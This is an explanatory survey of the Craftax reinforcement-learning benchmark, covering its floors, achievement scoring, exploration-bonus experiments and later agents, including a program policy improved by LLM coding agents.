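The full Craftax adds eight floors below the surface world and borrows many of its rules from NetHack. *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel, 2026) describes the rules in detail, in an explanation written for a language model.

The player starts each episode at the centre of the Overworld, a newly generated 48-by-48 grid of cells, with no items and with health, food, drink, energy and mana (magical energy) all at 9. The agent sees an area 11 cells wide and nine high around the player and has no map of the rest. It can choose any of 43 actions at each step, but an impossible one, such as making a sword without wood, only uses up the step.

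The early game is much like Crafter, except that somewhere on the grid is a ladder down to the first of the underground floors.

| Floor | Region | Hostile creatures (health) | Points for first arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Overworld | Zombie (5), skeleton (3) | none |
| 1 | Dungeon | Orc soldier (7), orc mage (5) | 3 |
| 2 | Gnomish Mines | Gnome warrior (9), gnome archer (6) | 3 |
| 3 | Sewers | Lizard (11), kobold (8) | 5 |
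| 4 | Vault | Knight (12), archer (12) | 5 |
| 5 | Troll Mines | Troll (20), deep thing (6) | 5 |
| 6 | Fire Realm | Pigman (20), fire elemental (14) | 8 |
| 7 | Ice Realm | Frost troll (24), ice elemental (16) | 8 |
| 8 | Graveyard | Necromancer, with waves of the others | 8 |

The game's 19 creatures are the 16 in the first eight rows and three harmless ones that the player can eat (cows, snails and bats). The game generates every floor anew for each episode, but each floor keeps the same general features. The Dungeon has lit rooms with chests and fountains, and the Gnomish Mines are dark caves where the agent can see little without torches.

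The ladder out of the Overworld is always open. On each of the seven floors from the Dungeon to the Ice Realm, the ladder down stays locked until the player has killed eight hostile creatures there, so the player must win at least 56 fights before meeting the final boss. Even the first fights are dangerous, because a player starts with 9 health and, without armour, loses 3 to each blow from an orc soldier.

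Better equipment helps, but no single style of fighting works everywhere. The strongest sword, the diamond sword, does 8 points of damage. A pigman in the Fire Realm resists 90% of physical damage and all fire damage, so an agent with that sword and no other improvements needs 25 blows to kill it. An ice enchantment on the sword adds 4 points of ice damage, which a pigman cannot resist, and reduces the number of blows to five. The enchantment requires a sapphire, 9 mana and a special table in the Sewers, three floors above the Fire Realm. An agent can also fight with a bow, which is always in the first chest opened in the Dungeon. It can learn fireball and iceball spells from books found in chests in the Sewers and the Vault.

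The player also earns an experience point on first reaching each new floor and can spend it on dexterity, strength or intelligence. Dexterity strengthens arrows and slows hunger, strength adds health and makes swords hit harder, and intelligence improves magic. Each attribute starts at 1 and stops at 5, so maximizing all three would take 12 points, but a whole game supplies only eight. The agent has to choose which attributes to improve, and a choice made on floor 1 may not matter until floor 6.

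Potions test whether an agent can learn within one episode. They come in six colours and have six effects: gaining 8 or losing 3 points of health, mana or energy. The game shuffles which colour has which effect for every new world, and there are 720 possible pairings. An agent can find out what a red potion does by drinking one, but it has to remember the result, and what it learned about red potions in earlier episodes doesn't help. Drinking an unknown potion at 3 health is a serious risk, because one of the six effects would kill the agent.

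In the Graveyard, enemies from the earlier floors attack in eight waves, from zombies and skeletons to frost trolls and ice elementals, and deal 50% more damage than before. The boss, the Necromancer, is invulnerable during a wave. After each wave, the player must reach the Necromancer and hit it once to start the next wave. The eighth hit wins the game. An episode ends when the player wins, dies or reaches 100,000 steps.

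### How the points add up

As in Crafter, the agent earns points the first time it reaches each achievement in an episode. The achievements fall into four tiers.

| Tier | Achievements | Points each | Points in total | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 25 | 1 | 25 | Collect wood, defeat a zombie, make a torch |
| Intermediate | 18 | 3 | 54 | Enter the Dungeon, find the bow, drink a potion |
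| Advanced | 15 | 5 | 75 | Enter the Sewers, learn a spell, enchant a sword |
| Very advanced | 9 | 8 | 72 | Enter the Fire Realm, defeat the Necromancer |
| All | 67 | | 226 | |

Matthews and colleagues say Craftax has 65 achievements, and most later work repeats that number. Their own list has 67, and the rewards add up to the standard maximum of 226 only if all 67 are counted. The error does not affect any scores.

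At first every achievement was worth one point. Agents that entered the Dungeon usually died there soon afterwards, and they learned to stay on the surface. Entering the Dungeon earned no more than picking up a sapling, and an agent that died there lost all the points it could still have collected above ground. With the tiers, entering the Dungeon is worth as much as three surface achievements, and so is defeating each new kind of orc.

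Craftax keeps Crafter's reward of 0.1 for each point of health gained and penalty of 0.1 for each point lost. These nearly cancel out over an episode because the agent can only recover health it has lost. An agent that starts with 9 health and dies loses 0.9 points overall, which is small compared with the maximum score of 226.

The benchmark score is the average reward in an episode as a percentage of the maximum of 226. Hafner had acknowledged that agents optimised Crafter's geometric-mean score only indirectly. Craftax scores agents on the reward they train on. The drawback is that the score depends heavily on how the designers weighted the achievements. The advanced and very advanced tiers hold 147 of the 226 points, so an agent that reached every basic and intermediate achievement in every episode would score only 35%.

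Matthews and colleagues set two interaction budgets, both with symbolic observations:

- *Craftax-1B* allows one billion steps and tests exploration, long-term planning and continual learning. At five steps per second, about the speed at which the designers played, a billion steps would take a person more than six years without a break.
- *Craftax-1M* allows one million steps, a little over two days of such play, and tests how much an agent learns from little data. Matthews and colleagues saw its main value in letting researchers try out an idea almost at once.

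### Three ways to reward curiosity

The first experiments compared five agents. Ordinary PPO uses a network with no memory, and PPO-RNN adds a recurrent network. The other three were PPO with an *exploration bonus*, an extra reward that the learning program gives for novelty. The bonus should help when the game's own rewards are rare, because it gives the agent a signal to learn from between them. The agent trains on the game's reward plus the bonus, but only the game's reward counts toward its score.

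**RND**, or Random Network Distillation, uses two networks that read the agent's observation $s$. The first, $f$, has random weights that never change. The second, $\hat f$, learns to copy the first one's output. The bonus is the copying error:

$$r^{\text{RND}} = \lVert \hat f(s) - f(s) \rVert^2$$

The copy is inaccurate for observations unlike any the agent has met, so these earn a large bonus. As the agent sees similar observations again, the error and the bonus shrink. The original algorithm also divides the bonus by a measure of its recent spread and estimates the future value of the bonus separately from that of the game's reward (*Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents*, 2026).

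**ICM**, the Intrinsic Curiosity Module, rewards the agent for events that it fails to predict. A network $\phi$ compresses each observation into a short list of numbers. A second network takes the numbers for the current observation and the agent's action, and predicts the numbers for the next observation. The bonus is proportional to the error of that prediction, written here with a hat, as in *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025):

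$$r^{\text{ICM}} \propto \lVert \hat\phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_{t+1}) \rVert^2$$

To avoid the noisy-television problem, ICM trains $\phi$ on a separate task, predicting the agent's action from two successive observations. This teaches $\phi$ to ignore anything the agent cannot influence, such as static on a screen. *CIG* (2026) points out that ICM remains vulnerable to randomness in the results of the agent's own actions. Such randomness is common in Craftax. For example, searching grass yields a sapling one time in ten, and the agent cannot learn to predict when.

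**E3B**, Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses, starts afresh in every episode. It trains $\phi$ in the same way as ICM but makes no predictions about the future. Its bonus is

$$r^{\text{E3B}} = \phi(s_t)^\top C_t^{-1}\, \phi(s_t)$$

where the matrix $C_t$ summarises the $\phi$ values from earlier in the episode, plus a small constant $\lambda$ on the diagonal. The bonus is large if the current observation differs from all the earlier ones. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.1 and $\phi(s_t)$ has length 1. The bonus is 10 if the episode has contained nothing similar, 0.91 if exactly the same thing has occurred once before, and 0.1 after ten times. RND and ICM compare the present with the whole of training, so a type of place that the agent saw often a million steps ago is no longer interesting. With E3B, it becomes interesting again in each new world. Earlier research had found that this works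 better in generated worlds, so E3B looked like the best candidate for Craftax.

### The results

Each agent was trained with ten seeds. The percentages come from the scoreboard that Matthews and colleagues keep with the game's code. The third column gives the same results in points out of 226.

| Agent | Craftax-1B | Points | Craftax-1M |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-RNN | 15.3% | 34.6 | 2.3% |
| PPO with RND | 12.0% | 27.1 | 2.2% |
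| PPO | 11.9% | 26.9 | 2.2% |
| PPO with ICM | 11.9% | 26.9 | 2.2% |
| PPO with E3B | 11.0% | 24.9 | 2.2% |

After a million training steps, the agents had learned only the simplest achievements, nearly all of them inherited from Crafter, and they performed almost equally well. After a billion steps, memory clearly improved performance, but exploration bonuses did not. RND and ICM scored within a tenth of a percentage point of plain PPO, and E3B scored significantly lower.

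Matthews and colleagues suggest that the game's own rewards come often enough for an agent to learn from them without help, so a bonus would only distract it. That fits the surface world, where an agent can at first pick up a new point every few steps. In *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2026) gave agents specially designed Craftax levels with particular goals. The agents collected the same easy early rewards and ignored the goals until the team added a bonus for each goal, set to at least twice the agent's average score in the ordinary game.

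The explanation works less well underground, where rewards are much further apart and an exploration bonus should help. There the agents seem to have been held back more by poor fighting than by poor exploration. They entered the Dungeon regularly but rarely survived long enough to kill the eight creatures that unlock the next ladder, and a reward for seeing new things does little to help an agent win fights.

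The experiment also had limits that could have put the bonuses at a disadvantage. Matthews and colleagues tuned the PPO settings first, one at a time and with a single training seed, and reused them for the other agents. They tried only a few values of each new setting that the bonuses introduced. They also built the bonuses on PPO without memory, so the results do not show whether curiosity would help an agent that can remember where it has been.

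Nishimori, Parmas and colleagues (2026) later repeated part of the comparison in *Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying*, running the official code for a billion steps with five training seeds. PPO scored 11.66% and PPO with RND 11.68%. Both used an *entropy bonus*, a small reward for keeping the action probabilities spread out, as the 2024 agents had. Without it, PPO fell to 9.3% and PPO with RND to 9.6%. This simple form of exploration therefore added over two percentage points, while RND added nothing measurable on top of it.

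Hafner had also tested Crafter agents that trained only on a novelty bonus, without the game's reward. Those using RND averaged 0.7 points, compared with 2.1 for agents that acted at random, although the spread between runs was large.

### What the agents learned to do

The curves for individual achievements record how often agents reached each one during training. They show what went right and wrong more clearly than the average scores do.

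All five agents quickly learned basic skills, such as making a wooden pickaxe. PPO-RNN reached the Dungeon much more often than the others, which accounts for most of its lead because the intermediate achievements there are worth three points each. Agents very rarely reached the Gnomish Mines, one floor below the Dungeon. According to the Craftax project page, no agent earned any advanced or very advanced achievements in a billion steps.

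Success rates on some achievements fell during training. Agents learned to kill zombies early on but later did so less and less often, and PPO-RNN, the best agent overall, ended with the lowest rate. Zombies live only in the Overworld, so an agent that hurries down to the Dungeon meets fewer of them. It gives up a possible one point for a chance at several achievements worth three points each. Success rates on single achievements are therefore a poor measure of ability in Craftax, because they also depend on which achievements the agent pursues. A falling rate does not mean that the agent has forgotten how to fight zombies.

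Eating a home-grown plant shows the same choice in a more extreme form. A sapling takes 600 steps to ripen, and with the agents' discount factor of 0.99, a point 600 steps away counts for about 0.2% of a point now. PPO-RNN ignored plants entirely. E3B did best on this achievement, though not well, which suggests that its bonus got agents to try different things even though it lowered their overall score.

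A bug may also have kept agents from eating plants. Before version 1.5.0 of the game, it was hard or impossible for the first sapling an agent planted to ripen, in both Craftax and Craftax-Classic. Matthews and colleagues expect the bug to have had little effect on published results, because agents so rarely ate plants. But the bug could be part of the reason they so rarely did, including in the Craftax-Classic runs where eating a plant was the one achievement agents almost never reached. Eating a plant is worth only one of Craftax's 226 points, so the bug makes no difference to the Craftax ranking.

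### Ten billion steps and one human player

PPO-RNN's reward was rising faster than before at the end of the billion steps, so the agent might have needed more training. Matthews and colleagues ran it for 10 billion steps with four training seeds, but the score barely improved and the agents still did not get into the Gnomish Mines.

The late rise appeared again near the end of the longer run, at about the same score. Matthews and colleagues attribute the rise to the *learning rate*, the size of each adjustment to the network, which their program gradually reduces to zero over a run. Large adjustments keep disturbing what the agent has learned, and the policy can settle as they get smaller. If experience had caused the rise, the longer run should have pulled ahead soon after the first billion steps.

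Ten times more steps barely changed the score in Craftax, whereas a thousand times more steps took PPO most of the way to the maximum in Crafter. The Craftax test covers only one algorithm, with settings chosen for the shorter run, and later agents have scored higher within one billion steps. Still, it shows that an agent can stop improving long before it masters the game.

People can finish Craftax with the maximum score. One of its designers first completed a perfect run, with every achievement in one episode, after about five hours of play. The designer knew the rules thoroughly and could pause for as long as necessary before each move, whereas the agents began with no knowledge and had to learn even what the actions do. The five hours are therefore a poor guide to how fast a newcomer would learn. Matthews and colleagues believe that a player without prior knowledge could eventually achieve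 the maximum score, but they did not test this. They also published a small set of recorded games by people of mixed ability, and only one of those games reaches the end.

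## What makes a benchmark hard: later results on Craftax

A person who knows the rules can finish Craftax, while the best agent of 2024, PPO-RNN, collected about 15% of the available points after a billion steps. At least four things could explain this gap, and each would need a different remedy.

| Source of difficulty | Example in Craftax | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Few samples | A million steps equal about two days of play | More steps, or learning more from each step |
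| Deep exploration | The Sewers lie behind two locked ladders and 16 kills | Starting episodes deep in the game |
| Long delays between act and reward | A planted sapling ripens after 600 steps | A separate reward for the distant goal |
| Missing knowledge of the rules | The agent has to discover what a pickaxe costs | A manual, a list of possible actions or the source code |

Since 2024, research groups have tried nearly all of these remedies, usually to raise a score and rarely to find out what makes the game hard. Their gains still give a fair idea of which difficulties matter at each budget.

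### A million steps

Under the small budget, the best agents use a *world model*, a network that learns to predict the next observation. They train largely on sequences that the network generates, so they need fewer real environment steps.

*Identifiable Token Correspondence for World Models* (Kim, Sun and colleagues, 2026) repaired a common fault in such models. Its model cuts each frame into patches, and a transformer predicts all the patches of the next frame in parallel. Nothing keeps these predictions consistent with one another, so a zombie can appear in two neighbouring cells at once, or vanish, and these errors accumulate over long sequences. Kim and colleagues added a matching step after the prediction. For each patch of the new frame, it either copies a nearby patch from the old frame or accepts a new one from the transformer, and it can copy each old patch at most once.

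After a million steps of full Craftax, their agent averaged 7.1% of the maximum, or 16 points. The previous best was 6.6%, and the 2024 agents had all scored about 2%. On Craftax-Classic the new agent reached 72.5%, or 15.9 of 22 points, more than the 14.3 points that human experts averaged in Crafter. The experts still unlocked a wider range of achievements, scoring 50.5% on Hafner's geometric mean against the agent's 35.6%. A better way of encoding each patch's position in space and time raised the Craftax-Classic return from 68.6% to 71.9%, and the matching step added only the last 0.6 percentage points.

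The agent collected about 16 points in both games, although the larger game offers ten times as many points as the smaller one. A million steps are apparently enough to learn much of the surface world but little else.

The sample limit is also partly a choice to save environment steps rather than computing time. Kim and colleagues' agent needed 48 hours on one RTX 3090 for its million steps of Craftax-Classic. PPO with a billion steps finishes within an hour on a newer consumer GPU and scores about 20 points. If simulation is fast, the shortage of samples is a difficulty only because the benchmark imposes it.

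### When more steps stop helping

Craftax-Classic is harder than PPO's average return of 20 out of 22 points suggests, because the average obscures how often agents reach the hardest achievement, finding a diamond. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a small rise from 19.8 to 20.5 points corresponds to finding a diamond in about 60% of episodes instead of about 20%. Every Craftax-Classic world contains at least one diamond, so the failures are not due to maps without one.

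In *SCALAR*, Zabounidis, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained six standard agents for a billion steps each, and the best found a diamond in 46.9% of episodes. Training for ten times as long does not seem to fix this. In one Craftax-Classic run of 100 billion steps, the agent saved after 10 billion steps found a diamond in only 35% of episodes. The agents differ, so the two figures do not show that the extra training did harm, but they make it hard to call the game solved. Because the diamond is worth one point out of 22, an agent can average over 90% of the maximum return and still miss the diamond in most episodes.

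### The billion-step record

On full Craftax, the best known agent trained for a billion steps in November 2025 was PPO with a transformer memory, which scored 18% of the maximum. A transformer looks back over stored summaries of earlier steps, whereas a recurrent network keeps one running summary. The best learned result of 2026 appears to be 21.6%, from the first of the two Zabounidis papers. The table gives every score as a percentage of 226 points.

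| Agent | Score | Points |
|---|---|---|
| PPO without memory (2024) | 11.9% | 26.9 |
| RePPO, without memory (Nishimori and colleagues) | 11.9% | 26.8 |
| PPO-RNN (2024) | 15.3% | 34.6 |
| PPO with transformer memory (best known, November 2025) | 18% | 41 |
| PPO with hybrid memory | 19.4% | 43.9 |
| The same, with a list of possible actions | 20.2% | 45.6 |
| The same, with the list and a classifier | 21.6% | 48.8 |

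The last three rows are from Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues. Their agent without memory scored 26.9 points, the same as the 2024 agent after a billion steps, so they very probably also trained for a billion steps. Their hybrid memory combines a transformer with S5, a modern kind of recurrent layer.

Memory accounts for most of the progress. Going from no memory to the hybrid added 17 points in one set of experiments. This makes sense because the game has no map, so an agent has to remember where it saw water or a ladder.

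Changing how the agent explores from one action to the next has done much less. Nishimori and colleagues designed RePPO to explore without any bonus. It trains the policy to maximize the expected best result of several tries, whereas ordinary PPO maximizes the expected result of one. Suppose one of two buttons gives a point, and the agent is 75% confident that it knows which. With a single try, it should always press the favored button, for an expected 0.75 points. If only the better of two independent tries counts, it should press that button 75% of the time, for an expected 0.81, because mixing covers the case where its belief is wrong. RePPO can also use fractional numbers of tries. With 1.2 tries it scored 11.87% on Craftax, compared with 11.85% for the best version of PPO with an entropy bonus. RePPO therefore replaces the entropy bonus without meaningfully improving the score, and every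 agent without memory has ended up near 12%.

### Actions that do nothing

At any moment most of Craftax's 43 actions are impossible, and trying one wastes a step. Zabounidis and colleagues showed that trying impossible actions also does lasting damage to learning. When an action achieves nothing, PPO lowers its probability. The network shares most of its weights across situations, so the probability also falls in places where the action would work. For example, an agent can go down a ladder only when standing on one, and a new agent spends nearly all its time elsewhere, so it becomes less likely to try going down even when it is on a ladder.

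For a simplified network, they proved a bound on the probability of such an action $a$ at a place $s^*$ where it would work but which the agent has not yet visited:

$$\pi_T(a\mid s^*)\le \frac{e^{-K_T}}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of actions and $K_T$ is the sum of the downward pushes over $T$ updates. In Craftax, the probability of descending while standing on an open ladder started at 1 in 43 (2.3%), fell below 0.01% within 50 million steps, and stayed below 1% for more than 100 million steps. An entropy bonus keeps the probability from falling below a minimum, which may partly explain why the bonus added over two percentage points in Nishimori and colleagues' experiments while RND added nothing.

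The usual solution is a *mask*, a list from the game of the actions that are currently possible, used to set the probability of all others to zero. The mask raised the hybrid agent's score from 43.9 points to 45.6. When Zabounidis and colleagues removed the mask at test time, the agent scored −0.9, the health penalty for dying without unlocking anything, because it had never learned to tell possible actions from impossible ones. They therefore trained the network to predict the mask as well. This agent reached 48.8 points with the real mask at test time and 43.2 with its own predictions, slightly below the 43.9 of the agent that had never had a mask.

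The record of 21.6% thus depends on an action mask from the game, which the 2024 agents did not have. The symbolic observation already contains nearly everything that determines whether an action is possible, so the mask supplies rules rather than hidden facts. Knowing those rules added at most five points. But the mask covers only a small part of the rules. With it, the agent knows that it can go down a ladder, but not that it should have made armour first.

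### The first locked ladder

*SCALAR* gives the most precise account of where learned agents get stuck. Its billion-step experiments count how often agents pass successive points in full Craftax.

| Agent | Enters the Dungeon | Opens the Dungeon's ladder | Enters the Gnomish Mines |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-RNN | 89.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PPO with transformer memory | 96.5% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| SCALAR | 58.4% | 35.0% | 9.1% |
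| SCALAR without saved states | 58.9% | 11.5% | 1.3% |
| SCALAR without saved states or corrections | 22.9% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

The counts confirm that ordinary agents fail at fighting, not at navigation. They can practise fighting the Dungeon's creatures only while they are alive there.

SCALAR addresses this by having a language model read a game manual and propose skills, each with its requirements and effects. For example, making a stone pickaxe requires wood, stone and a nearby table. A planner puts the skills in order, and PPO trains a separate part of the network for each one until it succeeds 30% of the time. Once a skill starts to succeed, the language model uses the successful episodes to correct its description of that skill. In the main version, the program also saves the game state when a new skill becomes possible and starts many later episodes from there.

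Restarting the agent from saved states directly tests how much deep exploration limits it. Without restarts, almost none of its training steps went to killing the eight orcs. With frequent restarts, more than 60% of training steps went to whichever skill it was learning, and success at entering the Gnomish Mines rose from 1.3% to 9.1%. Restarts made hardly any difference for the diamond in Craftax-Classic, which requires a much shorter chain of steps, and success was 85–90% with or without them. Deep exploration is therefore a severe problem on the Dungeon floor but a minor one above it.

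The language model initially overestimated the materials needed for a diamond at 19 wood, 11 stone and 3 iron, when 9, 5 and 1 are enough. Without corrections, the success rate for diamonds fell from 88% to 67%. Zabounidis and colleagues also changed the recipes. When a crafting table required more wood than the manual listed, success fell to 0.7% without corrections and recovered to 86.7% with them. Wrong knowledge of the rules can thus be as bad as none, but a few successful episodes are enough to correct it.

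The same experiments also provide evidence about long delays. After a billion steps, PPO-RNN never ate a home-grown plant in Craftax-Classic, and the best standard agent did so in 55% of episodes. SCALAR trained a skill for that goal alone and reached 91.7%. Without corrections it got 0%, because the manual did not mention that the agent has to eat, drink and sleep during the 600-step wait. The agent could handle the delay once it had a separate reward for the plant and had learned to survive until it ripened.

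SCALAR's agents entered the Dungeon less often than ordinary agents because they skipped surface fights that were not strictly necessary, and so had less practice at fighting. They also see a smaller map window than the standard one, plus the relative positions of important objects. The results are success rates for chosen goals, so they can't be converted to a percentage of the maximum reward of 226.

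Bornemann and colleagues roughly tested whether survival is the bottleneck, because agents' health in their two-billion-step Craftax runs could not fall below a minimum. An agent trained on the game's own rewards and then on the test task scored 39.2 out of 100 on their tasks in the Gnomish Mines, which ordinary agents rarely reach because they can die. These task scores are not Craftax scores, and the longer training and fine-tuning also helped. The game was still hard for agents protected from death. On the Navigation task, which also involves deeper floors, the same agent scored only 17.3, and the agent with self-invented skills scored 12.7.

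That second agent also found a way to explore in the dark. It had one skill for walking to the edge of the lit area of the Mines and another for placing a torch there. Because the second skill required the first, the agent kept alternating between them and lit up the cave as it went.

### Learning about 512 goals from every step

A billion steps may contain far more information than PPO uses. An agent that fails to find iron may still pass a lake, collect coal and meet a snail on the way. In *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once*, a paper led by Craftax's first author, Matthews, Jackson and colleagues (2026) tried to use all of this information. They defined 512 goals in Craftax, such as holding exactly five pieces of wood, standing next to a furnace or reaching a given floor. The agent receives one goal at a time and a reward for achieving it.

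Their method, LEO, uses Q-learning, in which a network estimates the return of each action directly. The network takes an observation and outputs 512 × 43 estimates, one for every pair of goal and action. After each step, it reduces the following error for all goals $g$ together:

$$\big(R_g(s')+\gamma\max_{a'}Q_g(s',a')-Q_g(s,a)\big)^2$$

where $R_g(s')$ is 1 if the new situation $s'$ achieves goal $g$. Learning about all 512 goals slowed training by only 34% compared with learning about one. Replaying each step separately for every goal would have been 264 times slower than LEO.

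On full Craftax, LEO made progress on many hard goals where PPO and ordinary Q-learning made little, but it did worse than they did on some easy ones. Matthews and colleagues think this is because LEO's network has to produce outputs for every goal at once, while an ordinary network is given the one goal it is pursuing. They therefore trained both kinds on the same experience. An ordinary network trained alone never learned to hold one piece of coal, but LEO learned to do it badly, and its successes were enough for the ordinary network to learn to do it well. Combining LEO with PPO gave by far the highest average success over the 512 goals.

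On the much simpler Craftax-Classic, with 136 goals, plain PPO was nearly as good. So the extra information per step mattered most where most episodes fail, which is also where exploration is hardest. Matthews and colleagues suspect that Craftax's 67 achievements are too sparse or too poor a signal to guide an agent through the game. An agent that mastered their goals could in principle play Craftax by pursuing the goal "reach floor 8", but LEO is far from mastering them. They measure average success over the goals, so LEO has no score out of 226 either.

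### A player written as a program

The largest improvement in play came from a *program policy*, an agent whose behaviour is written as ordinary source code. Gallego (2026), in *Continuation-Guided LLM Evolution of Program Policies and Goal Compilers in Craftax*, had coding agents based on GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 write and improve a C program that plays full Craftax. During development, the agents could read the simulator's source code and restart the game from any saved state. The finished program can do neither while playing. It receives normal observations as 843 numbers, keeps its own maps of ladders and supplies, and does not call a language model.

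The coding agents worked in rounds. In each one they edited the current program $P$ into a candidate $P'$ and compared the two from the same starting states with the same random numbers:

$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}_s\big[Y(P',s)-Y(P,s)\big]$$

Here $s$ is a starting state and $Y$ is the outcome of interest, such as whether the player reaches the last floor. Gallego used five kinds of feedback in turn, switching to the next when progress stalled. Afterward, he tested 25 saved versions of the program on the same 2,048 new worlds.

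| Feedback | Rounds | Starting states | What counts | Reached the last floor by the end | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Whole episodes | 1–10 | New worlds | Points, later the deepest floor so far | 0.29% | 84.5 |
| B. Floor by floor | 11–13 | New worlds where the program reaches floor $k$ | Reaching floor $k+1$ | 10.45% | 134.2 |
| C. Saved states | 14 | First arrival at important points | Reaching the last floor | 15.09% | 144.7 |
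| D. Persistent goals | 15–16 | Start of a goal, such as a trip for food | Reaching the last floor | 30.18% | 153.2 |
| E. Model checks | After 16 | Every step of the current program's play | Error of the program's beliefs about the game | 50.49% | 167.0 |

The last stage also included more work of type D, so model checks do not deserve all the credit for the final jump.

The feedback matters because an episode can fail on any floor. The chance of reaching the last floor is the product of the chances of leaving each of the eight floors before it. An overall rate of 0.29% corresponds to an average of about 48% per floor, and 50.49% to about 92%. The total score at the end of an episode gives little idea of which floor needs work, and code for the lower floors hardly ever runs.

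Working floor by floor can be a problem because the best way to reach the next floor may leave the player too weak for later ones. In Gallego's example, a routine that succeeds 90% of the time but then leaves a 20% chance of finishing has an overall success rate of 18%, while one that succeeds 80% of the time and leaves a 50% chance has a rate of 40%. In the real data, among 15 changes in round 15, those that helped more with reaching the next floor tended to help less with reaching the last one (rank correlation −0.71). One early-floor change cut arrivals at floor 3 by 1.85 percentage points but raised arrivals at the last floor by 4.33.

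Types C and D therefore replay the rest of the episode from a saved state and count only whether the player reaches the last floor. Type D also divides the work among coding agents by purpose. In about a third of the episodes that reached the Ice Realm, the player died on a trip back to an earlier floor. When one coding agent became responsible for these trips, the share of players who got through the Ice Realm rose from 41% to 64%.

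Type E compares the program's beliefs, such as where an arrow will land, with the true state of the simulator. The program does not yet act on the new beliefs, so its play stays the same and the comparison is exact. More accurate beliefs did not always improve play. A planner that used an accurate model of food and water halved the time the player spent without water, but arrivals fell by 2.3 points because the planner led the player past guarded water.

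#### Three control experiments

Gallego ran three controls to check whether the changes in feedback mattered, each of them once.

In the first, a coding agent started from the plateau at the end of type A with the same budget as round 11, but its instructions mentioned only the last floor. It came up with floor-by-floor scoring by itself but got only 1.46% of players to the last floor, compared with 4.74% in the main run. Another agent started from round 14 without the idea of goals that span several floors. It kept dividing the work by floor and reached 21.78%, compared with 28.08% in the main run.

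The most informative failure is the run from scratch, in which a coding agent received the simulator and the complete method, with saved states and goals, but no starting program. It used 737,000 output tokens, about as many as the first ten rounds, and tried 31 edits without adopting any. No version reached the last floor, so every edit scored zero. Although the agent could read all the rules, it had no score gains to build on. The main run had first raised the game's ordinary points, and those gains eventually produced the rare arrivals on the last floor that the later methods need.

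#### Beating the boss, and other tasks

The final version reached the last floor in 1,034 of the 2,048 worlds but beat the boss in 8.94% of episodes. Gallego then had the agents improve only the code that runs on the last floor, and victories rose to 28.37%. The number of arrivals did not change, so the whole gain came from the fight. After arriving, the player now won 56% of the time, up from 18%.

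He also split the program into a general part that handles movement, fighting and crafting, and 149 ordered rules that hold the strategy. Coding agents then wrote compilers, small Python programs that turn a new task into new rules. A typical task is to reach floor 1, return to the surface, collect six coal and then reach floor 2 with at least two coal left. The compilers were trained on tasks of two to four stages. On 48 new tasks of up to eight stages, they averaged 71.3% success, compared with 36.2% for the original program when it only had to respect the limits on spending materials. All the tasks stayed on the first four floors, so the result shows that the skills can be reused there, but not that they can be reused on the deeper floors, where they were hardest to acquire.

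#### What the program says about exploration

The first saved version of the program, before any later feedback, averaged 56 points, about 25% of the maximum. That is more than the best learned agent gets after a billion steps. The coding agents did not have to discover by trial and error that iron needs a furnace or that pigmen resist fire. Knowledge of the rules appears to be worth far more in Craftax than the five points that action masks suggested, provided it includes what things are for.

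Complete knowledge of the rules is not enough by itself, though. After ten rounds with it, the program had 37% of the points and reached the last floor in six of 2,048 worlds. The remaining difficulty was a long chain of fights and supply trips in which the player has to get nearly everything right on every floor. Saved states helped there, as in SCALAR, by giving practice at situations that are rare from a fresh start. Go-Explore's archive did the same for Montezuma's Revenge. In all three cases, much of the exploration depended on the simulator's ability to restore a state. Without it, a learner has to survive to the lower floors each time to practise there.

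The program's 167 points are 74% of the maximum, but they aren't comparable to the learned agents' scores. The learned agents have one billion steps, no access to the source code and, in the standard benchmark, no saved states. Gallego's coding agents had no limit on simulated steps. At one point in round 15, they played 16,384 worlds just to collect saved states. That took about 400 million steps if those episodes were half as long as the program's episodes in a later test, which lasted about 48,000 steps. The program also plays a C version of Craftax. A person decided when to change the feedback, so nobody knows how far the coding agents would have got unsupervised. There was only one run, and a second could stall somewhere else.

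A fair comparison would give learning agents and coding agents the same access. Among the learning methods, SCALAR comes closest to the coding agents' access because it uses a manual and saved states. Its agents entered the Gnomish Mines in 9% of episodes. However, its neural networks still had to learn to fight from reward alone, while the coding agents could read in the source code how much damage each blow does.

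## Coverage: one deep world or many small tasks

The scores in the last two sections all come from a single game. An agent that reaches the Gnomish Mines more often has become better at Craftax, but this doesn't show that it could land a spacecraft, solve a Sudoku or work out the rules of an unfamiliar game. How widely a result generalizes depends on the benchmark's *coverage*, the range of levels, tasks, rules and abilities it tests.

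### Four kinds of variety

A benchmark can have a great deal of one kind of variety and very little of another.

- *Levels* differ only in their map, while the agent's task stays the same.
- *Kinds of task* are the different things an agent may have to achieve, such as reaching a place or putting two objects side by side.
- *Rules of the world* determine what actions do. If they change between tasks, the agent has to find out by experiment what happens when, say, a key touches a ball.
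- *Abilities* are what an agent needs in order to succeed, such as memory, planning or precise control.

A designer can count the levels, tasks and rules in the program, but abilities are harder to count because researchers have to infer them from what agents can and cannot do.

Craftax has endless levels and calls for many abilities, but its only task is a fixed list of achievements, and the effects of the potions are the only rules that change. Matthews and colleagues contrast it in the Craftax paper with XLand-MiniGrid, a collection of small tasks that differ in meaning but are each much simpler than Craftax. They see Craftax as a test of deep exploration and XLand-MiniGrid as a test of wide generalisation.

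An environment can also include content that agents rarely encounter. In 2024, agents almost never got below the Dungeon, so enchanted swords, most spells and seven of the nine floors had almost no effect on their scores.

### Building tasks from goals and rules

DeepMind's XLand is the best-known attempt to train agents on a very large number of tasks. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) describes it as a space of generated 3D worlds and multiplayer games. DeepMind trained several generations of agents, each starting by learning from the best agent of the previous generation. The final agents had some success on all held-out tasks except a small percentage that people cannot do either.

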